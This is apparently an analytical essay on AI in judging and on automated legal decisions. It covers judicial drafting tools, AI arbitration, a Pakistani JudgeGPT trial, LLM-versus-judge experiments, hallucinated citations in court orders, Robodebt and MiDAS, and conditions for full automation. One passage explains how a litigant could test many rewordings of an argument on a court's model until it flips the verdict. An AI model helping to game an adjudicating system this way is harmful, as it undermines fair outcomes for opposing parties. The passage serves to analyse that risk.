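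Judges signed drafts written by other people long before AI. American trial judges often ask the winning side's lawyer to write the order. In 1985 the US Supreme Court criticised judges for copying such drafts word for word, but still treated the findings as the judge's own. A lawyer's draft is openly partisan and the other side can often object before the judge signs it, whereas a draft from the court's own software looks neutral and the parties may never learn that it existed.

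Careful editing is harder when there are many drafts. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Vos, 2026), Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, predicted that a judge presented with 1,000 machine decisions would end up approving them under pressure of time and money. At 20 minutes each, checking them would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. A court that expects the software to clear its backlog in days therefore leaves too little time to check the drafts properly.

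### Drafting tools in Frankfurt, Taiwan and China

Frankfurt's local court receives thousands of claims a year from passengers whose flights were late or cancelled. EU law fixes the compensation mainly by the distance of the flight, so many rulings are nearly identical. The court tested a tool called Frauke, which takes details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the parties' documents and suggests standard passages from earlier rulings. The judge decides who wins and chooses the passages. Judges wrote most of the text in earlier cases, so the tool is less likely than a chatbot to invent a legal argument. It can still influence the judge's decision if it misreads the delay or offers only passages that support one result.

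Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which runs the island's courts, went further in 2023 and announced a language model that would draft criminal judgments in two common kinds of case, drunk driving and handing over a bank account that fraudsters then use. Lawyers and campaigners objected that judges would come to rely on the drafts, and the Judicial Yuan postponed the model's trial run. The cases were repetitive, like Frankfurt's, but a conviction can send someone to prison. Deciding whether a person knew what their account would be used for may also depend on whether the judge believes their explanation.

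China has built AI into its courts more widely than most countries have, under the name "smart courts". Its systems search for similar cases, help draft documents and recommend sentences. Some also warn a judge whose proposed sentence departs from the usual range. The Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that AI may not decide cases in a judge's place and that its output is only for reference. Vos likewise notes that the Chinese model for criminal sentencing keeps a human in the loop.

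The warnings matter more than this formal rule suggests. In some Chinese courts they also go to the judge's superiors, so a judge may have to justify departing from the usual sentence but not following it. American pretrial officers who needed a supervisor's approval to override a risk tool rarely overrode it. Warnings can catch careless or corrupt sentences, but they can also discourage judges from departing from the usual sentence when the offender is unusual.

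### Private arbitration with an AI arbitrator

Private arbitration has gone further than the courts because both sides agree to it. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AI evaluates the claims and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the reasoning and the result. Vos could not establish whether the limit on claims was $25,000 or $50,000, but saw no objection in principle to competent businesses choosing this method.

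A person is responsible for the award, so the system formally supports a decision. But the reviewer starts with a complete draft, including the result, and there are no witnesses who might change the reviewer's mind. The reviewer also has to catch more errors than a trial judge would, because courts rarely reopen the merits of an arbitration award. The association could test its reviewers with old cases that have errors added to the drafts, as a benefits agency might test its officials.

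A rival product, Arbitrus, removes the human altogether. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. They are selling the product, so their claims are weak evidence of its quality. Arbitrus also seems to be for a different market from the construction scheme's, since paying $10,000 to settle a $25,000 claim would make little sense.

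Supporters of machine decisions often point to online marketplaces. Vos reports that eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent without human intervention. This shows that people will accept a machine's decision about a refund, but it is much weaker evidence that they would accept one about their liability for a road accident, because eBay mostly applies its own rules to small purchases.

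### A trial with 1,559 judges

The best evidence of how a language model changes judges' work comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 30 in England and Wales. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups: 1,197 received a chatbot called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course.

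JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which are now several generations old. When a judge asks a question, a keyword search finds the ten most relevant passages in about 129,000 rulings and statutes. The model uses them to write an answer with footnotes that link to each passage. It is instructed to cite only cases from that collection. Together, the footnotes and this restriction make invented cases less likely and easier to catch, although the model can still misdescribe a real one.

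Courts with more judges in the trained group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year per district, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly. Judges trained to use the tool used it four times as much as those who took the general course. The training also led them to ask for more help improving and summarising text and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check.

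The figures for resolved cases are less reliable than the trial's other results, because court records count cases by district and the researchers could not compare individual judges. Appeals are also a weak test of accuracy, since a losing party may have no money to appeal or may not notice the mistake. To measure writing quality, the researchers had a GPT model compare each judge's rulings from before and after the trial, and it rated the later ones slightly better. The combined views of two Pakistani lawyers matched the model's choices 70.6 per cent of the time, and the lawyers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time. The model therefore judged writing about as well as a lawyer would, but reading two rulings can't establish whether the right side won either case.

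The trial is good evidence for giving judges an AI tool, along with training and sources they can check. It is not evidence for letting the tool propose outcomes, because the training discouraged judges from having it write whole texts.

### When language models decide the same cases as judges

Other researchers have had language models decide cases themselves. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in an invented war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Both experiments varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students behaved like the model. Rewording the instructions did not make GPT-4o decide more like a judge.

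The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which Eric Posner, a law professor, described a later experiment. Human judges and AI models, including the newer GPT-5, had to work out which jurisdiction's law governed a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made legal or factual mistakes. The models applied the rules consistently and made no such mistakes.

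A model that follows precedent is an advantage for a litigant with a good case under settled law. But following precedent in an experiment is only part of judging. The researchers supply the facts, which a trial judge has to find among witnesses who contradict each other, and they choose a question that has a governing rule. Agreement with precedent shows that the model can recognise and apply the rule, but not whether it would notice that a precedent doesn't fit, or what it would do if there were none.

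People also disagree about whether the judges' sympathy was a mistake. If the law makes the defendant's character irrelevant, a judge who is swayed by it is treating similar defendants differently. But many legal rules use words such as "reasonable" so that judges can respond to circumstances, and *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (Norton and Rapoport, 2025), by a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, discusses the view that departing from a rule can be a strength. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments, with about 50,000 decisions, in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not balance legal rules against justice in the individual case as people do.

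Models can also change their answer when only the wording changes. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reanalyses a test in which another scholar put five legal disputes to GPT-4.1 in 2,000 different wordings. The verdict changed in no more than 3 per cent of the rewordings in two disputes, 2 to 9 per cent in a third, and roughly 30 to 50 per cent in the other two. All five came from the most contested questions that reach appeal courts, so ordinary cases should be more stable. Human answers vary too. On a set of legal questions, a typical person was 21 to 23 percentage points away from the average human answer, and GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were on average 20 to 24 points away.

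Advocacy may affect models in ways that lawyers wouldn't expect. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), some models argued cases and others judged them. The judging models consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither of two law graduates who read the arguments ranked it last. The graduates are a weak benchmark, since they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs of arguments, but the result still suggests that the models respond to something in an argument that people don't value.

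Other tests measure legal skill rather than judging. In a blind comparison by Salinas et al. (2026), law professors preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to their colleagues' about 76 per cent of the time. They were choosing the better answer for teaching, not the fairer decision between two parties. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to forecast every argued case in the US Supreme Court's latest term. The models were surprisingly accurate on some points, but the usual measures overstated how well they did. Simple accuracy is unreliable here partly because the court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so a program that always predicted reversal would score well.

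Most of these models are now a year or more old. Newer ones lead Vals AI's *LegalBench leaderboard*, a ranking on short legal tasks, with Claude Fable 5 at 88.6 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 87 per cent, so the benchmark leaves little room to show progress. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concluded in January that language models were "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers", where supporters want them to help interpret contracts and statutes. Better models may well overcome some of the objections about reliability, but greater skill cannot settle how much weight a judge should give to sympathy. A developer who trained a model to give sympathy more or less weight would be making that choice for every court that used it.

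### Court orders that cited invented cases

Language models sometimes invent legal authorities, and in 2025 several of these got past judges. In Georgia, a woman asked a court to reopen her divorce and set the decree aside. The court refused, issuing an order that the husband's lawyer had drafted and that relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife pointed this out on appeal, and in June 2025 the appeal court cancelled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. It suspected that AI had produced the citations.

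Two federal judges withdrew flawed rulings the following month. In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a securities case had attributed false quotations to real cases and misstated some of their outcomes. A lawyer in the case wrote to the court listing the errors. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had blocked a state law on diversity programmes with an order that named people who weren't parties and quoted words that weren't in the law. The state's lawyers asked for an explanation. Both judges later told the Senate that staff had used AI (an intern used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk used Perplexity in the other) and that the drafts had gone out without the usual checks.

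In August 2025, a junior judge in Andhra Pradesh, India, cited four non-existent rulings in a property dispute. When the losing side challenged the order, the judge said the citations came from a first attempt at using an AI tool and had seemed genuine. The state's High Court let the order stand because it considered the legal reasoning sound. The Supreme Court took up the matter in February 2026 and warned that basing a decision on invented rulings would be misconduct, not merely an error.

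In each case a party found the mistake after the judge had signed. That kind of check works best for people whose lawyers look up every citation, and badly for a tenant who has no lawyer. It also catches the errors that are easiest to find. Anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, and a court could have software check citations before every ruling goes out. A draft that gives a witness's evidence too little weight is harder to catch, because that can't be looked up.

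Vos calls the argument from such fabrications "entirely flawed", because anyone who puts their name to false material is responsible for it, whether it came from a pupil barrister or a machine. That rule assigns blame correctly, but it is less effective at preventing errors, since all of these judges were responsible for their orders and the errors still got through.

### What judges would allow

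The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales set out its approach on 9 October 2026 in its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which promises that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that the judge responsible must review, verify and approve every output used in judicial work. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no access to the web.

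Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, described AI to a parliamentary committee in June as "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art", according to Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026). Some of the tasks the judiciary has tested fit that description, such as transcription and redaction. The pilots also covered summaries, document analysis and chronologies, which are harder to separate from judging. Building a chronology, for example, involves deciding which events matter. The government next wants to test AI for judges and legal advisers in magistrates' courts, Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI* reports.

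American federal judges have less choice. Speakers at a judicial conference wrote in Lawfare that judges can avoid the most advanced models, try them through personal accounts on consumer terms, or rely on the AI features of their legal research services. Surveys cited in Posner's lecture found that most federal judges already use AI in some way. A ban would therefore probably push some of that use onto personal accounts, where the court can't protect confidential files or check what its judges asked.

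Lord Sales, now deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, is open to going further. In a speech reported in *Sales* (Hilborne, 2026), he suggested that low-value civil disputes might be suitable for experiments, and said that parties might agree to let AI decide a particular class of case. He also suggested that AI could make the first decision on matters such as planning or welfare, subject to review by a human court. He considered serious criminal cases very different.

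Sales also warned that automation bias grows as a machine becomes more reliable, until its human supervisor only rubber-stamps its output. Judges who stop researching and writing would lose the ability to check the machine at all. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) quotes him as saying the greater long-term danger is that people "gradually lose the ability to know whether it has got the answer wrong". He proposes training some lawyers and judges without AI. The rule that a judge must approve every output depends on something like this, because approval means little from someone who has never written a ruling unaided.

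### Whether people have a right to a human judge

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the law should not recognise a general right to have a human decide. He thought a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often serve people better. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, defends the human judge. In her 2025 report she nonetheless welcomed the Pakistani trial, as Mehmood and colleagues note, while insisting that judges stay responsible for any AI they use. The disagreement involves at least four arguments, which don't all support the same rule.

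Accuracy alone can't justify a permanent right to a human judge, because the right would lapse as soon as a machine made fewer mistakes. Human judges also overlook things. Feiner's *All rise for JudgeGPT* reports that Bridget McCormack, who now runs the American Arbitration Association, used to review complaints that Michigan's lower courts had failed to consider key evidence. A fair test would compare the machine with actual judges on the same kind of case, taking into account the delay that a shortage of judges causes. That test is feasible for flight-delay claims but much harder for disputes on which good judges disagree, because there are no agreed right answers.

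A party could practise on a machine judge, a weakness that ordinary accuracy tests would miss. Anyone with access to the court's model could try ten versions of an argument on it before the hearing, which nobody can do with a human judge. Suppose each rewording had an independent 30 per cent chance of turning a losing case into a winning one, which is within the range for GPT-4.1 on the most contested questions. A party who tried ten versions would then have a 97 per cent chance of finding one that won, and richer parties could try more. A court could limit this by keeping its model private and reducing the facts to a standard form, although secrecy would make the model harder for outsiders to test.

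The argument from reasons begins with Posner's view, reported by the University of Chicago Law School, that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even a perfect prediction of a good judge's ruling would be the wrong kind of decision, because it would rest on patterns in legal texts. Mystal (2026) objects in *What Happens When ‘Your Honor’ Is a Robot?* that a company's secret model could be altered without anyone knowing, and that nobody could argue against its workings on appeal.

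Judges' stated reasons may not be their real ones either, as Posner concedes and as the war crimes experiment suggests. Appeal courts review only the written reasons. They could review a machine's ruling the same way, so doubt about its real reasons is not enough to rule out machine judges. Mystal's point about secret alterations is stronger. A court can guard against these by fixing the version of the model, recording every input and letting the parties' experts test the model. It should not use a model whose supplier refuses to allow this.

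Dignity is a better argument for a human judge, but it doesn't apply equally to every case. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, says judging requires the ability to empathise with people's aspirations and failings (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*). A parent who may lose a child, or a defendant facing prison, can reasonably want to be heard by someone who understands what that would mean, even if a machine were more accurate. An airline disputing a €250 claim has no such interest, and its passenger may care more about getting the money soon. Delay can also be degrading. Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, and the people in them may wait years for the human judge they have a right to.

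Legitimacy concerns whether the public will accept a court's authority. In *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* (Botsford, 2026), Lord Reed, the president of the UK Supreme Court, calls AI a "public trust" issue for the courts. Sumption predicts that people will accept an adverse decision from a machine less readily than one from a person. A court could test this by asking losing parties in a voluntary scheme whether they thought the process was fair. Vos expects acceptance to grow once machines prove reliable. He observed in an earlier speech, *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary), that people generally don't object when AI decides the amount of a pension or benefit. But they may not know that it does, in which case their silence doesn't show that they accept it.

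Public acceptance would not be enough, because a court's authority also comes from law. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law". Vos thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that others disagree. He says that imposing machine decisions on unwilling parties would in any case require legislation. Sales tries to avoid this difficulty in his proposals. European human rights law already lets people waive some fair-trial rights, and it accepts specialist administrative decisions if a court supervises them properly. Under his model the human court would be the independent tribunal, so it would have to be able to correct the machine's mistakes, and people would have to be able to afford to use it.

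Consent also has to be real. Someone who can have a machine's answer in minutes or a judge's in two years may choose the machine only because they can't bear the wait, and a government could push more people into that choice by cutting the number of judges. Independence is a similar concern. If a justice ministry buys the model, sets its instructions and is also a party to many of the cases, it has more influence over the result than it could have over a human judge, even if the model rarely makes mistakes.

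## Choosing which legal decisions may be fully automated

Some legal decisions already take effect without a person making them, even as judges argue about whether a machine could ever decide a contested case. A camera photographs a speeding car, software finds the registered keeper, and a fine arrives in the post. Many car parks use a similar system, which compares how long a car stayed with the time its driver paid for.

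Even critics of speed cameras don't necessarily want an official to check every photograph. In June 2026 Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, voted 57 to 12 to require signs ahead of automated speed checks. The law's sponsors argued that measuring speed covertly undermined people's sense of justice, but they asked only that drivers be warned.

### Estonia's payment orders

Estonia's Ministry of Justice planned to automate the payment order, a quick procedure for collecting undisputed debts. In March 2019, Wired magazine described an Estonian project to build a "robot judge", an AI that would decide small claims. The ministry's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls that article misleading and denies that the public sector ever had such a project or ambition.

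A creditor files a claim online for up to €8,000, describes the debt and affirms that the information is honest. Under the 2023 text of Riigi Teataja's *Code of Civil Procedure*, the court then sends the debtor a proposal to pay, which must explain that the court has not fully checked the claim. The debtor normally has 15 days to pay or object, and does not have to give reasons for objecting. An objection moves the dispute to ordinary proceedings, or ends the case if the creditor has asked for that. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues an order that the creditor can enforce at once. Since May 2014 the code has allowed the court's information system to issue these orders unsigned if it can check the legal conditions automatically.

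Practice has moved more slowly than the law. In 2022, court officials still ran the procedure, using software that generated the documents. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Estonia* (2026) describes it as semi-automated, with people still checking jurisdiction and whether the documents reached the debtor. The procedure accounts for a large share of the courts' work. Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025* counts 31,120 payment-order matters and 37,538 other civil matters.

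An official's signature on each order would add little, because nobody in this procedure examines whether the debt exists. Unlike a judgment on a disputed civil claim, the order depends on the debtor's silence after receiving the proposal. However, ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that courts stopped handling consumer credit this way because the law obliges them to check whether the lender lent responsibly. The procedure has no stage for a judge to examine the evidence. The courts' decision may partly explain why payment-order matters fell by 34.3 per cent in 2025.

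### Convictions without a magistrate

England and Wales have gone further on paper by allowing automatic criminal convictions. Section 3 of the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* lets defendants charged with certain minor offences opt for a procedure in which they plead guilty online and the system records a conviction and imposes a standard penalty. Legal Futures' *Computer says ‘guilty’* reports the Ministry of Justice's assurance that nobody would be "sentenced by a computer or algorithm", because secondary legislation would fix the penalty for each offence in advance.

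*The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 (Commencement No. 4) Regulations 2023* brought the power into force on 7 November 2023. Ministers must still specify the offences it covers, and it is unclear whether they have specified any.

The law reform charity JUSTICE warned in its *Judicial Review and Courts Bill Briefing* (2021) that the bill prepared the way for a radical change to criminal justice. Kent Law Society had earlier questioned whether rail fare evasion was a suitable offence. Some fare offences require an intention to avoid paying, and a passenger who bought the wrong ticket by mistake might plead guilty just to end the matter. The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* removes the ordinary appeal to the Crown Court against an automatic conviction, although a magistrates' court can set aside a conviction that is unjust.

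The camera, the payment order and the online conviction all apply written rules to recorded facts: a speed, a missed deadline, a plea. None of them predicts what a person will do or needs machine learning. Pilving and Mikiver (2020) point out in *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* that many of Estonia's digital government services are also simple data processing. But a recorded fact may differ from the fact that matters in law. A debtor who doesn't respond may not owe the money, and a defendant who pleads guilty may have lacked intent. In Australia, a welfare agency overlooked a similar difference and sent false debt notices to hundreds of thousands of people.

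### How Robodebt produced a false debt from a correct tax record

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and those earnings determine their benefit for that fortnight. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. Its scheme, known as Robodebt, averaged a person's annual income across the year and treated the average as what they had earned each fortnight.

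Suppose a benefit pays A\$500 a fortnight. Recipients may earn A\$150 without losing anything, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. For fortnightly earnings $y$ between A\$150 and A\$1,150, the benefit is

$$B(y)=500-0.5\,(y-150)$$

A waiter earns A\$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims no benefits. The restaurant closes, and he earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year. In each of those he receives the full A\$500 benefit, or A\$6,500 in total. He has reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

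The tax office's figure for him is A\$26,000, which is also correct. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A\$1,000 a fortnight. At that income, his benefit would have been only A\$75, so the scheme would calculate that he had been overpaid A\$425 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A\$5,525. The 10 per cent penalty that the agency added to debts would raise this to A\$6,077.50. The calculation would have been right if he had earned A\$1,000 every fortnight.

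Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of ‘income averaging’ lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumed people had stable earnings all year. That was unlikely for people without regular full-time work, particularly students, whose academic year doesn't match Australia's tax year. Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017, and in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* he recalls thinking at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

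The waiter could have disproved the debt with his old payslips, but the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, and many people no longer had payslips from that long ago. The agency had the power to get these records from employers and banks but left recipients to find them. If they couldn't, the agency kept the averaged figure. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes this as shifting the burden of proof from the agency to the recipient. To claim a debt lawfully, the agency had to be satisfied that the person was overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual figure alone could not show.

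### What the Royal Commission found

The government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, in August 2022. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. The summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (Robodebt Royal Commission) concludes that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) quotes the report's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the preface, reprinted in *Report* (Tasmanian Times, 2023), Holmes calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

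The department had plenty of warning. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the report, the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept claiming debts based on averaged income alone until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that tribunal members had rejected averaging in numerous appeals. Each of those decisions helped only the person who had appealed, and the department kept using the same formula for everyone else.

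The government had unlawfully claimed about A\$1.76 billion from 443,000 people and collected A\$751 million of it, which it had to refund. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A\$112 million, including legal costs (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). The victims' lawyers appealed in 2024 and negotiated a new settlement, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. It provides A\$475 million in additional compensation, plus A\$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A\$60 million for administration (Services Australia, *New robodebt class action settlement*).

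The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered, so the average payment is A\$3,800. Fixed payments were due to begin in October 2026, but people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government at over A\$2.4 billion, several times what the scheme had collected.

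### MiDAS and the automatic finding of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a different mistake with MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. From October 2013 to August 2015, MiDAS made findings of fraud against people who had claimed unemployment benefits. It compared what claimants and employers had reported, and sent a questionnaire to claimants whose figures differed from the employer's. If someone didn't reply in time, or chose an answer the program counted as an admission, MiDAS could record fraud.

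Fraud requires intent, which payroll databases do not record. A claimant who enters wages under the wrong week produces the same mismatch as one who lies. MiDAS inferred intent from such mismatches, although it did not predict future events. It also made these inferences about old claims, some from 2007, whose details people could hardly remember.

Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases and that an initial state review found a 93 per cent error rate. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* shows that this rate applied to findings that no human had reviewed, so it should not be applied to all 50,000 cases. The University of Michigan (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

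Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a similar figure from the state auditor, who found that only 8 per cent of appeals upheld the fraud finding. That is weaker evidence about the system as a whole, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified people of the accusations, so they couldn't appeal in time. The state's fund of penalties and interest grew from \$3 million to more than \$69 million in about a year, which should have prompted someone to check the findings.

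The state later admitted that it had failed to have a person double-check the computer's conclusions and had made matters worse by automatically imposing large penalties, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. The agency took the money from people's wages and tax refunds. The Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) says the plaintiffs sued over seizures without due process.

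The litigation took almost nine years. A car workers' union and several claimants settled one lawsuit in 2017, and a lawyer for the plaintiffs expected more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed. In another lawsuit, which claimants began in 2015, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could recover damages from the state. The state then agreed to pay \$20 million, and a judge gave the settlement final approval in January 2024. Only people from whom the state had first taken money on or after a cut-off date could share in the settlement (Michigan Public, 2022).

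| | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| **Human reviewer** | Nobody had to check actual fortnightly earnings before claiming a debt | None for the automatic findings |
| **Rule** | Unlawful, because it treated an average as proof of a debt | Treated a mismatch or a missing reply as enough for fraud |
| **Data** | Usually correct, but for a year instead of a fortnight | Conflicting reports, some of them years old |
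| **Inference** | Assumed that earnings were steady | Assumed that an error was deliberate |
| **Appeal** | Available, but successful appeals didn't change the rule | Often too late, because people weren't properly told |

A human reviewer might not have prevented either failure. An official who divided the waiter's income by 26 would have claimed the same A\$5,525. To find and correct the mistake, the official would have had to telephone the restaurant and be allowed to use its answer instead of the formula's result.

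### The German test of discretion

To prevent such failures, German law limits which decisions a computer may make. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the law leaves the authority neither discretion over the result nor latitude in judging whether a requirement is met. This excludes the decision of an authority that "may" revoke a licence, because it has discretion over the result, and that of an examiner judging whether an essay deserves to pass, because the examiner has latitude in applying the requirement.

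Germany has separate rules for social benefits, but section 35a can still be tested on Robodebt. Australian legislation already allowed computer programs to make social security decisions, so the scheme would have met the first condition. Its central calculation would probably have met the second too, because the benefit formula gives an official no choice. How much the waiter earned in a given fortnight is a question of evidence with one right answer. The German test would have required a person to decide whether to waive a debt in special circumstances, but it would not have prevented the false debt.

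Section 24 of the same Act would have been a better defence. It requires authorities to investigate the facts themselves and, when they automate a decision, to consider relevant facts the person provides that the automatic process would miss. Leaving recipients to disprove an average is hard to reconcile with these duties. But they might not have stopped the scheme, which ran for four years in Australia even though averaging was unlawful there too.

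Estonia's Supreme Court has adopted a looser test than Germany's. Ivo Pilving, one of its judges, describes the case in the presentation *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*. The Environmental Board used an expert system to issue tens of thousands of logging permits a year, sometimes within seconds. Some were for forest in a "green network", an area with special environmental requirements. The municipality had set no specific conditions for protecting it, which left the board broad discretion, but nobody had programmed the system to take the area's needs into account. The court declared the permits unlawful, but accepted that a system may make standard discretionary decisions as long as an official decides complex or unusual cases.

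This permits useful automation that section 35a would forbid, but it requires the system to detect unusual cases. A program can't refer a case to an official because of a fact that is missing from its data. Other people may know that fact, so it is important that they can object before a decision is made. According to ERR News' *Estonia's top court*, the court also ruled that the board should have published each logging notification before issuing the permit, allowing perhaps a week or ten days for objections.

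Estonia's parliament passed a general law on automated administrative decisions in June 2026, by 46 votes to seven. Agencies were already making such decisions without an explicit legal framework. The law provides for telling people the reasons for a decision and how to challenge it.

### Six conditions for letting a system decide alone

An agency can turn this record into a checklist. It should fully automate a decision only if the rule is settled, the facts are reliable, the law leaves no discretion, the effect is reversible, the person gets notice before enforcement, and they can easily reach a human who can change the result. Checking each condition would have exposed a weakness in at least one of these systems, but none is enough alone.

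A rule is settled when the statute or the courts have made its meaning clear, and someone outside the agency should confirm that the program follows it. An agency's long use of a method is weak evidence that the law allows it. The Australian department had averaged incomes before Robodebt, so its staff could easily have mistaken that practice for the law. Requiring a rule to be settled does not prevent it from being harsh or ensure that the program's settings are up to date. For example, a speed camera still set to last year's lower limit will fine drivers who obey the current one.

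The facts are reliable only if the record contains the fact that the rule refers to, for the right person and period. Robodebt's annual figures covered the wrong period, and MiDAS's decisions required proof of intent, which no record could have provided. This condition does not rule out rare errors in good records, such as a fine for a car whose number plate a criminal has copied. If a camera network identifies the right car 99.9 per cent of the time and issues a million fines, 1,000 of them go to the wrong people.

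Reading the statute will usually show whether officials have discretion, but not whether programmers have exercised some. For example, somebody has to decide how many minutes late a driver may return to a car park before the system issues a fine. If the law doesn't set this limit, the decision is a policy for thousands of drivers, and the agency should make it openly. Checking for discretion also doesn't reveal whether a decision rests on bad evidence, as Robodebt shows.

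Repaying money that an agency wrongly took may not undo the harm. Someone living on A\$500 a fortnight may miss the rent long before a refund arrives. Robodebt's victims got their money back, but some had gone without food, and some had taken their own lives. An agency will overlook these harms if it judges reversibility only by whether it can repay the money. It should also ask how long a correction takes and what the person has to live on until then.

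Notice before enforcement lets people point out a mistake before it harms them. It fails when the letter goes to an old address, or when the person is too ill or frightened to open it, so an unanswered letter is weak evidence that the recipient agrees. Estonia's code deals with only part of this problem, by forbidding courts to serve a payment proposal on an individual through a public announcement.

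An easy way to reach a person matters even before there is a decision to appeal. Pilving describes a man named Tammer who tried to renew his weapons permit through an Estonian police portal. The form required a psychiatrist's certificate that he was still waiting for, so he could not submit his application for an official to consider. The Supreme Court excused his late application because the law requires authorities to accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for completing them.

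But this route helps only those who use it, and it can hide a faulty rule if staff quietly correct each decision that someone complains about without fixing the program. The tribunals in the Robodebt cases did put their objections to income averaging in writing, but the department still ignored them.

### A parking fine, a benefit debt and a night in jail

| Condition | Parking fine | Debt for past benefits | Pretrial detention |
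|---|---|---|---|
| **Settled rule** | Yes | Yes, for the benefit formula | No, judges weigh several factors |
| **Reliable facts** | Usually | Only with pay records for each fortnight | No, the risk is a prediction |
| **No discretion** | Yes for the fine, no for excuses | Yes for the sum, no for penalties and waivers | No |
| **Reversible effect** | Yes, if refunds are quick | Only partly, for someone on a low income | No |
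| **Notice before enforcement** | Yes | Possible | No, the person is already in custody |
| **Easy route to a person** | Possible | Possible, if that person can suspend recovery | Possible, but after time in jail |

The parking fine comes closest to passing. A system can issue it, as long as a person considers excuses such as a breakdown or a medical emergency. If the driver doesn't pay and the next step is to seize the car, the effect is no longer minor, so an official should review the case first.

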